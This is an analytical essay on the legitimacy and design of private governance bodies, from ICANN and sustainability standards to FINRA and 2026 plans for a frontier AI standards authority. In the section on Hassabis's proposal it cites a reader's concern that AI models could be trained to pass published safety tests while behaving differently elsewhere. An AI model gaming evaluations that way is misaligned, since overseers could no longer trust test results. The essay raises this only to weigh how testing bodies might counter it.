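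Confidence in how an organisation currently works is also only a proxy for believing that it has the right to rule. A passenger may have great confidence in an airline without thinking it has the right to govern anyone. The interviews ended before the dispute over the sale of .org and before ICANN postponed its accountability review, either of which could have changed people's minds.

A CircleID commentary (2023) described the 2021 findings as concerning and raised the question of how well ICANN had communicated the sources of its authority. Better publicity could increase awareness, and perhaps confidence, but it would not strengthen ICANN's right to rule.

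### Does attendance give anyone a mandate?

In CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, Lu Heng, who runs the IP-address company LARUS, attacks that right. Lu is also behind Cloud Innovation, which is in litigation with AFRINIC, so he has a large stake in limiting what registries may do. He argues that a stakeholder is someone a decision affects, that a principal is someone who can authorise it, and that attending a meeting does not make a stakeholder a principal.

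His figures show how few people take part. ICANN's 85th public meeting had 2,195 participants and an average of 47 people in the room per session. The committee that speaks for individual internet users has 15 members. At the address registry RIPE NCC, 1,039 of 19,713 eligible members (5.3%) voted in May 2025.

The RIPE figure is the weakest evidence. All those members could have voted, and some may have stayed away because they were content. The users' committee is a better example. Jongen and Scholte also note that the people who take part on behalf of users choose themselves and have little regular contact with the wider public. Chamber voting does not remove this problem. The FSC fixes how much weight each interest gets, but the members of its social chamber are whoever decided to join, and the founders chose which interests got a chamber.

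Equal seats can also hide unequal influence. Some of Jongen and Scholte's interviewees said that weaker English speakers hesitate to take the microphone, so they benefit less from an equal right to speak. These participants still have confidence in ICANN, but that does not answer the objection. Jongen and Scholte cite theories that people at a disadvantage often accept the order that disadvantages them.

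Lu would restrict registries to keeping accurate, secure and unique records, and would leave leasing, pricing and the location of customers to network operators and the market. A body that decides less needs less authorisation, and a narrow mandate helped ICANN refuse Ukraine's request. But leaving scarce addresses to the market is itself a decision about who gets them, and it favours companies that already hold many. Network operators also have no more of a mandate from internet users than ICANN's participants do.

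Pari Esfandiari, replying to Lu in July 2026, accepted that participation alone does not confer legitimacy. She thinks a body must keep earning it through representation, accountability, transparency and fair procedure. Lu answered that a body trying to earn more legitimacy will use it to claim more power. That is a real risk, but his alternative gives the people affected by a narrow rule no say in it. Esfandiari's approach at least gives them grounds to demand one.

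### Mueller's case against the word

Milton Mueller supports private internet governance but wants to stop calling it "multistakeholder". In CircleID's *Why We Need to Discard the Word “Multistakeholder”*, he objects that the word describes who takes part rather than who decides, so a UN agency where governments make every decision can call itself multistakeholder. He notes that the word does not appear in the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, which laid the foundations for ICANN. He prefers "Internet community self-governance" or "governance by non-state actors".

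Mueller was answering Alexander Klimburg, who sees multistakeholderism as the principle that makes internet governance legitimate. By Mueller's account, Klimburg pointed out that the 1998 US policy referred to working with all stakeholders, and that "the multistakeholders" had become a recognised category of participant in the UN cybercrime negotiations. Mueller replied that the cybercrime treaty was state-led from start to finish and that most human rights advocates were appalled by it. Being recognised as participants had not given the multistakeholders control of the outcome.

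Mueller is right that "multistakeholder" is often used loosely, but a definition that requires shared authority, like Raymond and DeNardis's, fixes much of this. His own term, "self-governance", justifies a rule when the people who make it are the people it binds, but ICANN's policies also affect millions of domain owners who have never taken part. "Governance by non-state actors" is more accurate, but it gives those owners no reason to accept the rules.

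Mueller argues more convincingly that participation is meaningless unless participants can make decisions or hold the decision-makers to account. He credits the 2016 reforms with making ICANN accountable to its community and to independent review. Those reviews have had mixed results, which makes this defence weaker than he suggests, but outsiders can at least check whether a body is accountable in these ways.

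### How the NETmundial Initiative lost its support

In April 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, 1,480 people from 97 countries met in São Paulo for a conference called NETmundial. Governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society produced a non-binding statement of principles for the internet. That November, ICANN, the World Economic Forum and Brazil's internet steering committee launched the NETmundial Initiative to put the principles into practice. It would help people with internet problems find partners and money, but would not make policy.

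The organisers planned a council of 25 with five permanent seats. They gave themselves three and offered the other two to the internet's technical organisations and the Internet Governance Forum, but nobody took up either seat. Critics compared the arrangement to the UN Security Council. The Internet Society and the Internet Architecture Board declined to support it, the EFF called it closed and opaque, and business groups also had doubts.

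The objection was that the organisers had awarded themselves a lasting privilege, five of the 25 seats, before anyone else had agreed what the initiative was for. Those seats would not have given them control, even if all five had voted together. The Internet Society and the leaders of the IETF wanted to settle the initiative's purpose before its structure. Some also feared that it would compete with the Internet Governance Forum, or give business and political elites too much influence. The Internet Society may also have been protecting institutions in which it already had a voice.

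The organisers dropped the permanent seats and promised to support the forum, but they did not win back the groups they had lost. In March 2015 the council held a working meeting at Stanford University and turned observers away. Its draft terms of reference then drew only 23 public comments, most of them highly critical. ICANN and the World Economic Forum, which had each contributed $200,000, withdrew shortly before the initiative's mandate ended in July 2016. By then the organisers had postponed the council elections, which they later cancelled.

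The NETmundial Initiative had the backing of the US and Brazilian governments and well-known council members, including Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. But it offered nothing that engineers and campaigners needed, so they could ignore it, and it depended entirely on their believing that it had a right to speak for them. The Agentic AI Foundation's eight platinum members hold a far larger privilege than NETmundial's organisers claimed, yet hundreds of other organisations have joined the foundation. Developers want to use the protocol it looks after, whatever they think of who holds its seats.

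## Which bodies last, and what does comparison show?

The NETmundial Initiative lasted 20 months, while ICANN, which helped launch it, has lasted 28 years. The two differ in money, mandate, support from engineers and control over a chokepoint, so comparing only these two can't show which difference mattered. Comparing many bodies might, if researchers include the ones that failed and define success. Few have done this, and the Global Challenges Foundation's 2019 review of the research found a shortage of large-sample data and of comparisons across bodies and issues.

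### The Johannesburg partnerships

At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, the UN promoted partnerships of public agencies, companies and civil society to carry out the summit's goals. More than 340 eventually registered. The register is useful because it includes partnerships that never did anything, which histories of successful bodies leave out.

*Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg 2015) examines what partnerships were doing more than five years after launch and whether this matched their publicly stated goals. The sample was about 330 partnerships, judging from the paper's counts.

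| Outcome | Partnerships | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no measurable output | about 125 | 38% |
| Output with no direct relation to the stated goals | 86 | 26% |
| Output that matched the stated goals | about 119 | 36% |

Even 36% is a generous estimate of the success rate, because a partnership that published a report on clean water could count as matching its goals even if no one's water improved. But Andonova, Faul and Piselli argue that partnerships have several kinds of effect on several groups of people. A test based only on stated goals would miss some of these effects, and would count a partnership as a failure if it replaced a bad goal with a better one.

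Many of the partnerships hardly existed as organisations. Only 30% seemed to have staff, 23% had office space and 15% had a budget plan. These figures cover the whole sample, so they don't show whether partnerships with staff and money did better than those without. Even if they did, the money may have followed the results, since donors prefer to back a partnership that is already working.

International organisations and state agencies led most of the partnerships. Hale and Mauzerall found in *Thinking Globally and Acting Locally* that less than 1% of the early funding came from the private sector. The partnerships' failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often private bodies fail.

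Pattberg and Widerberg also list nine conditions for success. Six concern the partnership itself: the right mix of partners, effective leadership, precise goals, sustained funding, professional management and regular monitoring. The other three are coordination among partnerships, a favourable political setting and a good fit with the problem. They drew the list from earlier research and discussed it with large civil-society groups, but did not test it on the Johannesburg sample. Some of the conditions are hard to apply. Pattberg and Widerberg concede, for example, that most writers call leadership essential without explaining how to get it.

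### MSI Integrity's verdict

The best-known negative assessment is *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School. It examined 40 initiatives that set international standards and have some way of checking that members follow them. The sample includes the FSC, its two main rivals and the Global Network Initiative, but not ICANN, the IETF or the W3C. The findings therefore apply to schemes that try to change how companies treat people and the environment, not to bodies that keep networks compatible.

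MSI Integrity asked whether multistakeholder initiatives protected people's rights, held companies to account and gave victims a remedy. It concluded that the "grand experiment has failed".

| What MSI Integrity looked for | How many initiatives had it |
|---|---|
| Affected people on the governing body | 13% of those that disclose its membership |
| A grievance mechanism | 27 of 40 |
| Published outcomes of specific complaints | 7 of those 27 |
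| A public list of suspended or expelled members | 11 of the 18 with power to discipline members |
| Direct measurement of effects on the people concerned in the past five years | 5 of the 20 oldest |

The last row both supports and weakens the verdict. If 15 of the 20 oldest initiatives have not recently measured their effects, nobody can be sure that they had none. MSI Integrity bases its claim about results on documented abuses at certified farms and factories, a decade of interviews, and academic reviews that found few benefits. This is good evidence that the schemes miss serious abuses, but it doesn't show how workers would have fared without them. That would require a comparison with similar workplaces outside the schemes.

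*The New Regulators* (2017), an earlier survey of 45 initiatives by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, was more cautious. Its researchers took their data from the initiatives' own websites and recorded whether a feature existed, not whether it worked, so they warned readers against treating the results as a scorecard. They found that only 40% of initiatives had a process through which communities or individuals could report abuses, while the 2020 survey found grievance mechanisms in 68%. Different definitions seem a more likely explanation for the gap than the creation of so many new procedures in three years.

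MSI Integrity argues that multistakeholder initiatives entrench corporate power because campaign groups need companies' agreement to pass any major reform, and run out of money and staff while they seek it. Counting board seats can't detect this problem, and in 2017 civil society was the largest group on 18 of the 43 boards that the researchers could compare.

Bennett Freeman, who has worked with four of the initiatives, including the Global Network Initiative, thinks the verdict is premature. In *Time to Bury MSIs?—Not so Fast*, Freeman (2020) argues that the founders meant them to supplement governments and that each had a limited purpose, though he admits that all four have fallen well short of perfect consistency. It's fair not to blame a body for missing a goal it never had. But MSI Integrity found that more than three quarters of the initiatives in its database use words such as "sustainable",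 "fair" or "responsible" in their names or missions, which suggest a much broader purpose to the public. Both sides want governments to regulate as well, so they disagree mainly about how much a voluntary scheme can add.

### Births, crowding and decline

Another line of research studies whole populations of organisations. Abbott, Green and Keohane's *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance* applies to global governance a theory that sociologists developed by studying businesses such as banks and restaurants. The theory assumes that most organisations are too rigid to change much, so a population changes mainly because new kinds of organisation appear and old ones close. Each kind needs its own mix of members, money and recognised authority, called its niche. When a new kind gains acceptance, its numbers rise quickly. As the niche fills, the organisations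 in it compete for the same resources, and their number levels off and often falls.

Private regulators that work across borders barely existed in 1985. By the time Abbott and colleagues wrote, several researchers had each counted 60 or more transnational bodies in climate policy alone, most of them founded after 2000. Meanwhile, states were creating about 20% fewer intergovernmental organisations than before. Abbott and colleagues attribute the growth of private bodies to their being cheaper to set up, more flexible and less constrained by existing organisations. They call their study a "plausibility probe" and chose climate policy because the theory was most likely to fit there. Their figures count bodies that exist, so they can't show which designs last longest.

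Later figures fit the predicted slowdown. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center found that, of the 45 initiatives they surveyed, more than 80% began before 2010 and only three began in the five years before the survey. Marx, Depoorter and colleagues (2024) report in *Global governance through voluntary sustainability standards* that the number of such standards rose sharply after 1990 but has recently stagnated. They think the market is probably saturated and consolidating.

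MSI Integrity offers another explanation, that campaign groups have lost faith in the model. Counts of new schemes can't distinguish between the two explanations. If crowding were the only cause, we would expect founders to have moved into industries without schemes, but the 2020 review still found none specific to health care or finance. Perhaps states already regulate those industries so heavily that a private scheme has little to add.

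A scheme can also shrink because it gets stricter. The certified area of coffee fell by 33% between 2017 and 2021, mostly because the area certified by one scheme, 4C, shrank. Marx and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because 4C tightened its standard, which would fit the worked example of a club with costly rules.

What the surviving schemes achieve depends heavily on where they operate. Among the studies Marx and colleagues review, one found that FSC certification had no significant effect on deforestation in Mexico, another that it slowed the conversion of native forest to plantations in Chile, and a third that certified forests held more mammals than uncertified ones. The FSC has the same chambers and voting rules everywhere, so its governance can't explain why Chile and Mexico differ. Pattberg and Widerberg's description of the FSC as highly effective is therefore too simple.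 Certified coffee smallholders also adopted practices that saved them money more often than practices that added long-term costs, much as Responsible Care had better results on accidents than on emissions.

### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

The strongest comparative evidence on self-government comes from fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. Until the 1980s many scholars assumed that the users of such a resource would ruin it unless a government or a private owner took over. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had managed one successfully for generations. Their detailed rules varied widely, but in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight principles that lasting arrangements tend to share:

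1. Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
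7. Governments let the users organise themselves.
8. In a large system, local groups run local matters within wider ones.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, scored 91 later studies on how well they supported these design principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33 and the 82 empirical ones about 3.9, so critics objected mostly on theoretical grounds.

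They then coded 77 field cases. A case counted as a success if its author reported good long-term management of the resource, and as a failure if its author reported a clear breakdown. For every principle, at least twice as many cases fitted the theory (the principle was present and management succeeded, or it was absent and management failed) as contradicted it. The link was statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except the eighth, which was significant only at the 10% level.

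This evidence is much better than any from studies of private regulators, partly because it includes failures. But Cox and colleagues left ambiguous outcomes out of the calculation, which makes the pattern look cleaner than it is. Few authors discussed all eight principles, so each test used a different set of cases and none could show whether one principle matters once the others are in place. An author who admires a community may also be quicker to notice its fair rules. However, the 31 studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them at least as strongly as the 60 that set out to evaluate them, so researchers probably did not just find what they were looking for.

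### Is a name registry a commons?

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies these principles to ICANN and presents it as a successful example. In his account, ICANN's constituencies set clear boundaries, its policy process lets affected parties help make the rules, and open meetings and independent reviews provide monitoring. The community can start with pressure and escalate to removing directors, and ICANN has nested layers of decision-making. He describes these matches without measuring anything, and he does not discuss the second, sixth or seventh principle.

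Ostrom's principles concern resources like fish in the sea, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. Raymond, in *Puncturing the Myth of the Internet as a Commons*, argues that the internet has neither property, because congestion is local and extra capacity relieves it, and because states, access providers and paywalls exclude people every day. He prefers to call it a set of nested clubs, each with its own membership rules.

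The two tests give a mixed answer for a name registry. Anyone may consult the root zone, and lookups don't make it less useful, so it is close to a public good. An individual name can have only one owner, and the registry can easily exclude everyone else by refusing a second entry, so names are more like private property that a club hands out. IPv4 addresses resemble a commons more closely because early applicants could use up a finite pool, but a registry can refuse those applicants too.

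Fisheries and ICANN also differ in their incentives. A fisher who exceeds the agreed catch gains while the others hold back, so a fishery needs guards. Network effects keep operators on the shared root, so ICANN can survive with much weaker policing than a fishery can.

Even if the principles did apply, ICANN would meet only some of them. Harré's examples of monitoring and sanctions concern the community's control over ICANN's board, whereas Ostrom's concern the people who use the resource. ICANN's contracts are a better match, since ICANN can warn a company that sells domain names before taking away its right to sell them. Harré's examples are also weak evidence of control over the board, because the reviews were paused and the removal power has not been used.

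ICANN most clearly fails Ostrom's sixth principle, on resolving disputes. Trademark owners have a fairly quick and cheap procedure for disputes over individual names, but the independent review of ICANN's own decisions is neither quick nor cheap. The third principle holds only in part, because most domain owners never take part in making policy. Whether the seventh holds depends on the home state, as AFRINIC's experience shows. ICANN has lasted for decades despite these failings, so its control of the root zone and the widely shared interest in having a single list probably matter more to its survival than Ostrom's principles do.

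### What the comparisons can't settle

Studying only survivors can make a useless feature look valuable. Suppose founders set up 100 bodies, 80 with chamber voting and 20 without. Twenty years later, 24 of the 80 and 6 of the 20 still exist. Someone who examines the 30 survivors will find chamber voting in 80% of them and may conclude that it helps bodies last, but the survival rate is 30% with or without it. Anyone who uses a sample of existing initiatives, such as MSI Integrity's, to explain survival risks this error. Using the Johannesburg register avoids it, but many of the partnerships listed there were little more than announcements.

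Founders also choose which problems to take on, and this can bias a comparison for or against a design. ICANN's founders chose a task on which nearly everyone wants the same basic result, which makes its design look good. Freeman says that his four initiatives took on problems that seemed intractable at the time, so their poor results may reflect the problems more than the design. If we compared ICANN with a human-rights scheme, we would credit ICANN's rules with some success that came from its easier task.

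How long a body lasts is a poor measure of its effect. An interviewee in *Beware zombie partnerships!*, from the Global Development Incubator, a non-profit that helps to build partnerships, used the phrase "zombie partnerships" for those that carry on without achieving much. MSI Integrity likewise complains that initiatives present the number of factories they have audited as proof of impact. Closure also does not always mean failure, since a partnership may close because it has finished its work.

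There are also too few similar bodies to test several features at once. Five features that a body either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways, far more than the number of private bodies that control a chokepoint. The five regional internet registries come closest to a controlled comparison because they do the same job under similar rules. Only AFRINIC went years without a board, so the design they share can't by itself explain that failure.

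The table below rates the evidence for the features that recur across these studies and the earlier cases. "Strong" means many cases or several careful studies agree, "moderate" means there is some comparison or a consistent record with an obvious weakness, and "weak" means the evidence is one or two cases or an untested argument. "Effects" are changes outside the body, such as lower emissions.

| Feature | What the evidence concerns | Strength | Main evidence and its limits |
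|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a resource that participants need | Survival | Moderate | ICANN and the address registries have lasted, but they all do a similar job |
| Outside penalties, from insurers, regulators or buyers | Effects | Moderate | Responsible Care without sanctions did not speed up emission cuts; INPO's record is good but has no comparison group |
| Outside audits on their own | Effects | Moderate, and mostly negative | Audits made little measurable difference to Responsible Care; results for sustainability labels vary by place |
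| Clear boundaries, monitoring by users and penalties that start small | Effects | Strong for local commons, weak for private regulators | The field cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | Effects | Strong for local commons, weak for private regulators | The same field cases; ICANN has survived without it for disputes over its own decisions |
| Precise goals and a narrow mandate | Decisions and effects | Weak | Pattberg and Widerberg recommend precise goals; a narrow mandate helped ICANN to refuse Ukraine's request |
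| Staff and steady funding | Effects | Weak | Most Johannesburg partnerships lacked both, but no figures compare those with and without them |
| Chamber voting | Decisions | Moderate | The FSC's votes show each chamber blocking motions; no study links chambers to survival |
| Independent review of leaders' decisions | Decisions | Moderate | Panels found breaches at ICANN, but claimants often got no remedy |
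| Seats for affected people | Effects | Weak | Few initiatives have them, and MSI Integrity did not compare results with and without them |
| Rules that keep a board and money in place during a crisis | Survival | Weak | AFRINIC's crisis is the main case |

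## Could frontier AI developers regulate themselves through a private body?

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, can put a member out of business even though its members fund it. That combination appeals to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one, but without a federal supervisor, on which most of FINRA's power depends.

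### Where FINRA's power comes from

In 1938 Congress let associations of securities dealers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the next year. It became FINRA in 2007, when it took over much of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory work.

Membership was optional at first, though from the 1960s the SEC directly regulated brokers that did not join. Congress ended that option in 1983, and nearly every firm that trades securities with the public must now belong. A firm that leaves loses that business, and this penalty is large enough to satisfy the participation condition for almost any firm.

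FINRA gets most of its income, which is more than $1 billion a year, from members' fees. It accounts for fines separately, and its board has to approve how it spends them, which reduces the temptation to fine firms for the money. The board has 22 seats: eleven for people without material ties to the industry, ten for industry figures and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, with small firms choosing three, medium-sized firms one and large firms three. A big bank pays far more in fees than a small broker, but paying more doesn't get it extra seats.

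When FINRA's staff accuse a firm of breaking the rules, a panel hears the case, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a FINRA council made up mostly of outsiders, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC looks at the facts afresh and can reduce or cancel a penalty, but can't increase it. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules, and it can amend them itself and remove FINRA's governors.

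Critics still think FINRA is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, studied FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA did not label any firm in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. One year is a short test, since FINRA's procedure gives a firm time to cut staff before the label applies.

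Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has made the more basic complaint that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. If a firm saves $20 million a year by ignoring a rule and has a one-in-four chance of a penalty each year, it comes out ahead on average unless the penalty exceeds $80 million. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine FINRA had ever imposed.

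### When the dealers ran the regulator

NASD's worst failure came while it owned the Nasdaq stock market, whose dealers it also policed. In 1994 the finance scholars William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 of Nasdaq's most actively traded shares. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 70 of the 100 shares they almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, which investors pay, at 25 cents a share or more when it could have been 12.5 cents. Christie and Schultz suspected tacit collusion. Soon after newspapers reported the findings, dealers in several of the largest shares began using odd eighths, and the gap fell by nearly half.

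In 1996 the SEC concluded that NASD had not properly investigated the dealers' pricing or enforced its own rules against them, and that the dealers had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. It also moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, gave outsiders a majority on its board, and began selling Nasdaq in 2000. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

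The SEC had supervised NASD throughout, so federal oversight does not by itself prevent capture. The reform happened because two academics could analyse price quotes that anyone could obtain. Most of the comparable evidence about AI, such as incident logs and tests of unreleased models, stays inside the companies. Outsiders could catch a lenient AI regulator in the same way only if it published that kind of data.

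### What the courts require

Under the US Constitution, Congress can't hand government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control over how the body uses it. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, sued on this ground when FINRA tried to expel it. FINRA's expulsions normally took effect before the SEC reviewed them, so a firm could be out of business by the time it won its appeal. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to succeed on this point, and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. The ruling left FINRA's other powers alone, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

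Courts have applied the same principle to horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority the power to write national safety and anti-doping rules under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could reject the authority's rules only if they conflicted with the statute. Weeks later Congress let the FTC write and change the rules itself, and another appeals court upheld the amended law.

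An AI body that could keep a model off the US market would raise both issues. A company would lose sales from the first day of a ban, as an expelled broker does, so a public agency would probably need the power to review the ban before it did lasting damage. The agency would also need authority over the body's tests and thresholds. Few agencies have enough technical staff to do either quickly.

### Hassabis's proposal

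In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis argued that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, he proposed a new US standards body, under federal oversight, that would develop benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share those models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber, biological and other threats and for resistance to attempts to bypass their safeguards, working with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security is involved. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

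Hassabis wanted most of the body's funding to come from industry, because it would need to hire leading specialists and pay for large-scale computing. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. He did not say how many seats each group would get, and Kahn only presumes the companies would have some. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary.

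The idea drew unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed anything like a licensing regime for AI, preferred it to direct government regulation. But the heads of the leading companies disagreed about who should have the final say. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from the first day. Altman wanted a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

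In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, welcomed the plan, particularly its role for independent experts. In 2023 he had urged the US Senate to require testing before release. A reader commenting below the article raised a problem, citing the Volkswagen diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. If the body publishes its protocol, companies can train models to do well on the test and behave differently elsewhere. If it keeps the protocol secret, a company that fails can't easily tell whether the test was fair. To reduce both problems, the body could publish the general criteria, change the individual tests often and let an independent reviewer see them after a dispute.

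Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a version of the plan, modeled on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The SEC would have overseen the new body. But Congress gave the SEC its powers over self-regulatory bodies to police securities markets, so requiring AI developers to join one would almost certainly have taken a new law.

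### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

White House officials drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on industry standards before the government went any further. The most detailed public account of these events is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of reporting by The Information, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

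Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began their discussions before Amodei's call in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to set up the body without government oversight, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

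The authority's planned functions are narrower than those Hassabis proposed. According to 李, it would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. CAISI had also lost its director, who resigned in July after about three months.

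The group had also discussed who might lead the authority, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet contacted some of these people. Barnes and Christiano are leading experts, but METR might seek certification from the authority as an evaluator, and Christiano has ties to one of the companies that would have to follow its rules. A body that recruits from such a small field needs conflict-of-interest rules before it makes its first appointment.

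Reports differed on how far the plan had got. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, from earlier in September, said the companies were considering a self-regulatory body, and OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with the other two. The Information described them as pushing ahead, with a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) had reported in July that Hassabis hoped a body would be operating before the end of the year. The authority does not appear to have launched by 5 December 2026. After the companies met administration officials on 3 December, the White House announced a timetable covering each company's own auditor and board, but not a shared authority.

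AI companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes work on safety practices, supports research and lets its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. It doesn't certify models or impose penalties.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as planned | Frontier Model Forum |
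|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Self-regulatory body or public-private partnership | Agreement among companies | Non-profit that companies founded |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary testing at first, then a condition of US release | Undecided | Voluntary |
| Funding | Members' fees and fines | Mostly from industry | No terms announced | Mainly from members |
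| Board | More outsiders than industry figures | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided | Member companies |
| Checks | Examines firms and monitors trading | Tests models | Certifies auditors; own testing undecided | None |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | None announced | None |
| Public review | SEC reviews rules and penalties | Federal oversight, details open | None | None |

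The planned authority is closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA on sanctions and public review. It would still add common rules for reporting incidents, which would make companies' records easier to compare, and certification of auditors, which the forum does not provide. But a person who had taken part in the forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions to answer public worries without solving the underlying problem.

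### Who would enforce the rules?

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out that reports of the plan had not described any enforcement powers. If the authority can only publish standards, it will resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in the 1990s, which wrote detailed codes but expelled no members. The temptation to cheat is also much larger in AI. If a company could earn $1 billion by releasing its model a month early, a one-in-four chance of a penalty would deter it only if the penalty exceeded $4 billion, which is more than any voluntary body has ever collected in a fine.

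Supporters of a voluntary start can argue that nobody yet knows how to test these models well enough to justify a ban. They can add that companies will share more with testers who can't punish them, and that a body that begins this way can tighten its rules as the tests improve. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety organisation LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted independent audits and a clear, precise plan for moving to mandatory rules. Senator Bernie Sanders rejected voluntary industry standards and called for binding international rules.

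Bengio's condition is right, because Hassabis's essay does not specify who would decide when the tests are reliable. If the member companies decide, each has a reason to say the tests are not quite ready. The founders could instead set a date or let an independent panel decide. Either way, Congress would still have to pass a law to put the decision into effect, and by late November 2026 it had not passed any of the federal bills on independent audits.

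National enforcement would also address only part of the problem. Kahn notes that a US requirement could bind foreign companies that want American customers, and that other countries might adopt the results, in the way that many rely on US drug approvals. The requirement would not apply to a model that a foreign state built for its own military and never sold. ITPro reports that China has called for a global organisation open to every country, so it has little reason to accept an American one.

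### Cohere's "cartel" charge

The planned authority could hurt competitors even if it never punished anyone. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities. According to The Decoder, this avoids the charge that large companies want regulation in order to hold back small ones, but it does so only while a small company stays small. Suppose an assessment costs a developer $50 million in staff time, computing and documentation. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $500 million. A challenger would face this cost just as it became good enough to compete, and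 the established companies would have helped choose the benchmark that triggers the assessment.

Open-source developers would also find it harder to do what Hassabis wanted, which was for companies to work with the body on serious vulnerabilities that appear after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, but a developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies. A rule about fixing problems after release therefore suits companies that keep their models closed, though it may still be justified because a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw is a risk.

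According to 李, the working group did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to face the first assessments, although the authority's standards could apply to them later. This spares them the early costs but may also leave them out while the founders write the rules. Hassabis's plan to put open-source representatives on the board was better in this respect. How much it would have helped depends on their share of the votes, since the Agentic AI Foundation shows how little influence one seat among nine can give.

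### Antitrust without a federal supervisor

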